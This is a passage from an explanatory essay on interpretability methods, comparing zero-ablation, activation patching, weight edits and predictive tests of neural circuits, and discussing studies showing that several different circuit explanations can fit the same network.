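Ablation tests whether the output depends on a component, but the result depends on what replaces the component. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons that influenced how Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting these neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct option by 27 per cent, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. The effect also appeared on rephrased and new questions.

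Replacing the neurons' activations with values from other capital questions changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. The model relied on the neurons' constant signal, but there was no evidence that they carried information about the particular question. Without this test, the earlier results would normally count as good evidence that the neurons help to select the right city. Replacing A's activity with its activity on a different input is therefore more useful for showing that A informs B than replacing it with zero.

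Ablating one route at a time also works badly when routes cancel each other. Removing only the direct position input to the newline feature would leave the other route's effect uncancelled, and the resulting change could make position seem important. Removing both position inputs would be a fairer test.

An intervention's strength also affects what it proves. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values to change the model's output, and they usually reported the range of layers with the largest effect. These results show that a feature can influence the output in the expected direction, but they are weaker evidence of how much it does so at its normal strength.

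### What weight editing and prediction add

Editing the weights tests a connection on every input at once, but editing only one connection is hard. Turner and colleagues point out that removing a single virtual weight does not correspond to any edit of the original parameters. Suppose A writes along (1, 0), B reads along (0.6, 0.8) and C reads along (0.8, 0.6). To cut the connection to B, we can subtract the part of A's output that B reads, which leaves (0.64, −0.48). The virtual weight from A to B falls from 0.6 to 0, but the weight from A to C also falls, from 0.8 to 0.22.

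Merullo and colleagues' edits to single directions in S-inhibition heads have the same limitation. The edits changed what those heads send to every later layer, not just to the name mover, so they are strong evidence that the directions matter but weaker evidence about any one connection.

Predicting new cases tests the whole explanation. Researchers correctly predicted errors on long lists from the structure of the bracket circuit. Predictions from the addition circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku had mixed results. For 36 + 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had computed the last digit by adding 9 to 9. By the same reasoning, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should give 92, but the model answered 91. A researcher who had tried only the first intervention might have trusted the explanation too much.

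Correct predictions of the output still do not establish which mechanism the model uses. *how far can observation take us* calls a part of a network "observationally faithful" if it gives the same output as the full model for every input in a chosen set. A circuit can meet this standard and still work differently from the model, as the lookup table in the cross-layer transcoder shows.

### Whether there is only one correct explanation

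More than one explanation of a network can pass every available test. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, looked for such cases in networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

They applied the field's usual criteria. A circuit had to reproduce the network's outputs by itself, and an interpretation of it had to assign logical values to its neurons consistently. Changing an internal variable of a proposed algorithm had to have the same effect as the corresponding change in the network. Many circuits reproduced the outputs perfectly, and a single circuit could have several valid interpretations. Two different algorithms also matched the network perfectly under these interventions, each in more than one location.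 This is possible because one can compute XOR as "at least one but not both" or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

All these explanations describe the same weights, so they must agree on how strongly one neuron feeds into another. They can still differ in which connections they include and what the neurons are taken to represent. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it is good enough to predict or control the network. For safety, this would be acceptable only if the competing explanations also gave the same predictions for untested inputs.

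Networks that small may have unusually many alternative mechanisms, but Yavuz found alternatives in pretrained models with one to two billion parameters. Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one about *The Lion King* whose answer is Scar and whose intermediate answer is Simba, then copied the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?" and checked whether the model now preferred Simba. Across three models, this kind of change switched the preference to the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying random neurons never did.

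Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. For the *Lion King* question, four neurons were enough to switch the preference in one of the models. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch the preference. This happened more often when the model was less confident in its original answer, though Yavuz chose the cut-off for confidence after seeing some of the results. Activations from unrelated questions also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect may be general disruption.

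Two subsets can each be sufficient because a model can send the same information by two routes. In that case, the model can use A to inform B even though B does not need A. The subsets also had much weaker effects on other questions than on rephrasings of the original, so a subset that is sufficient for one question may provide little evidence about how the model answers other questions.
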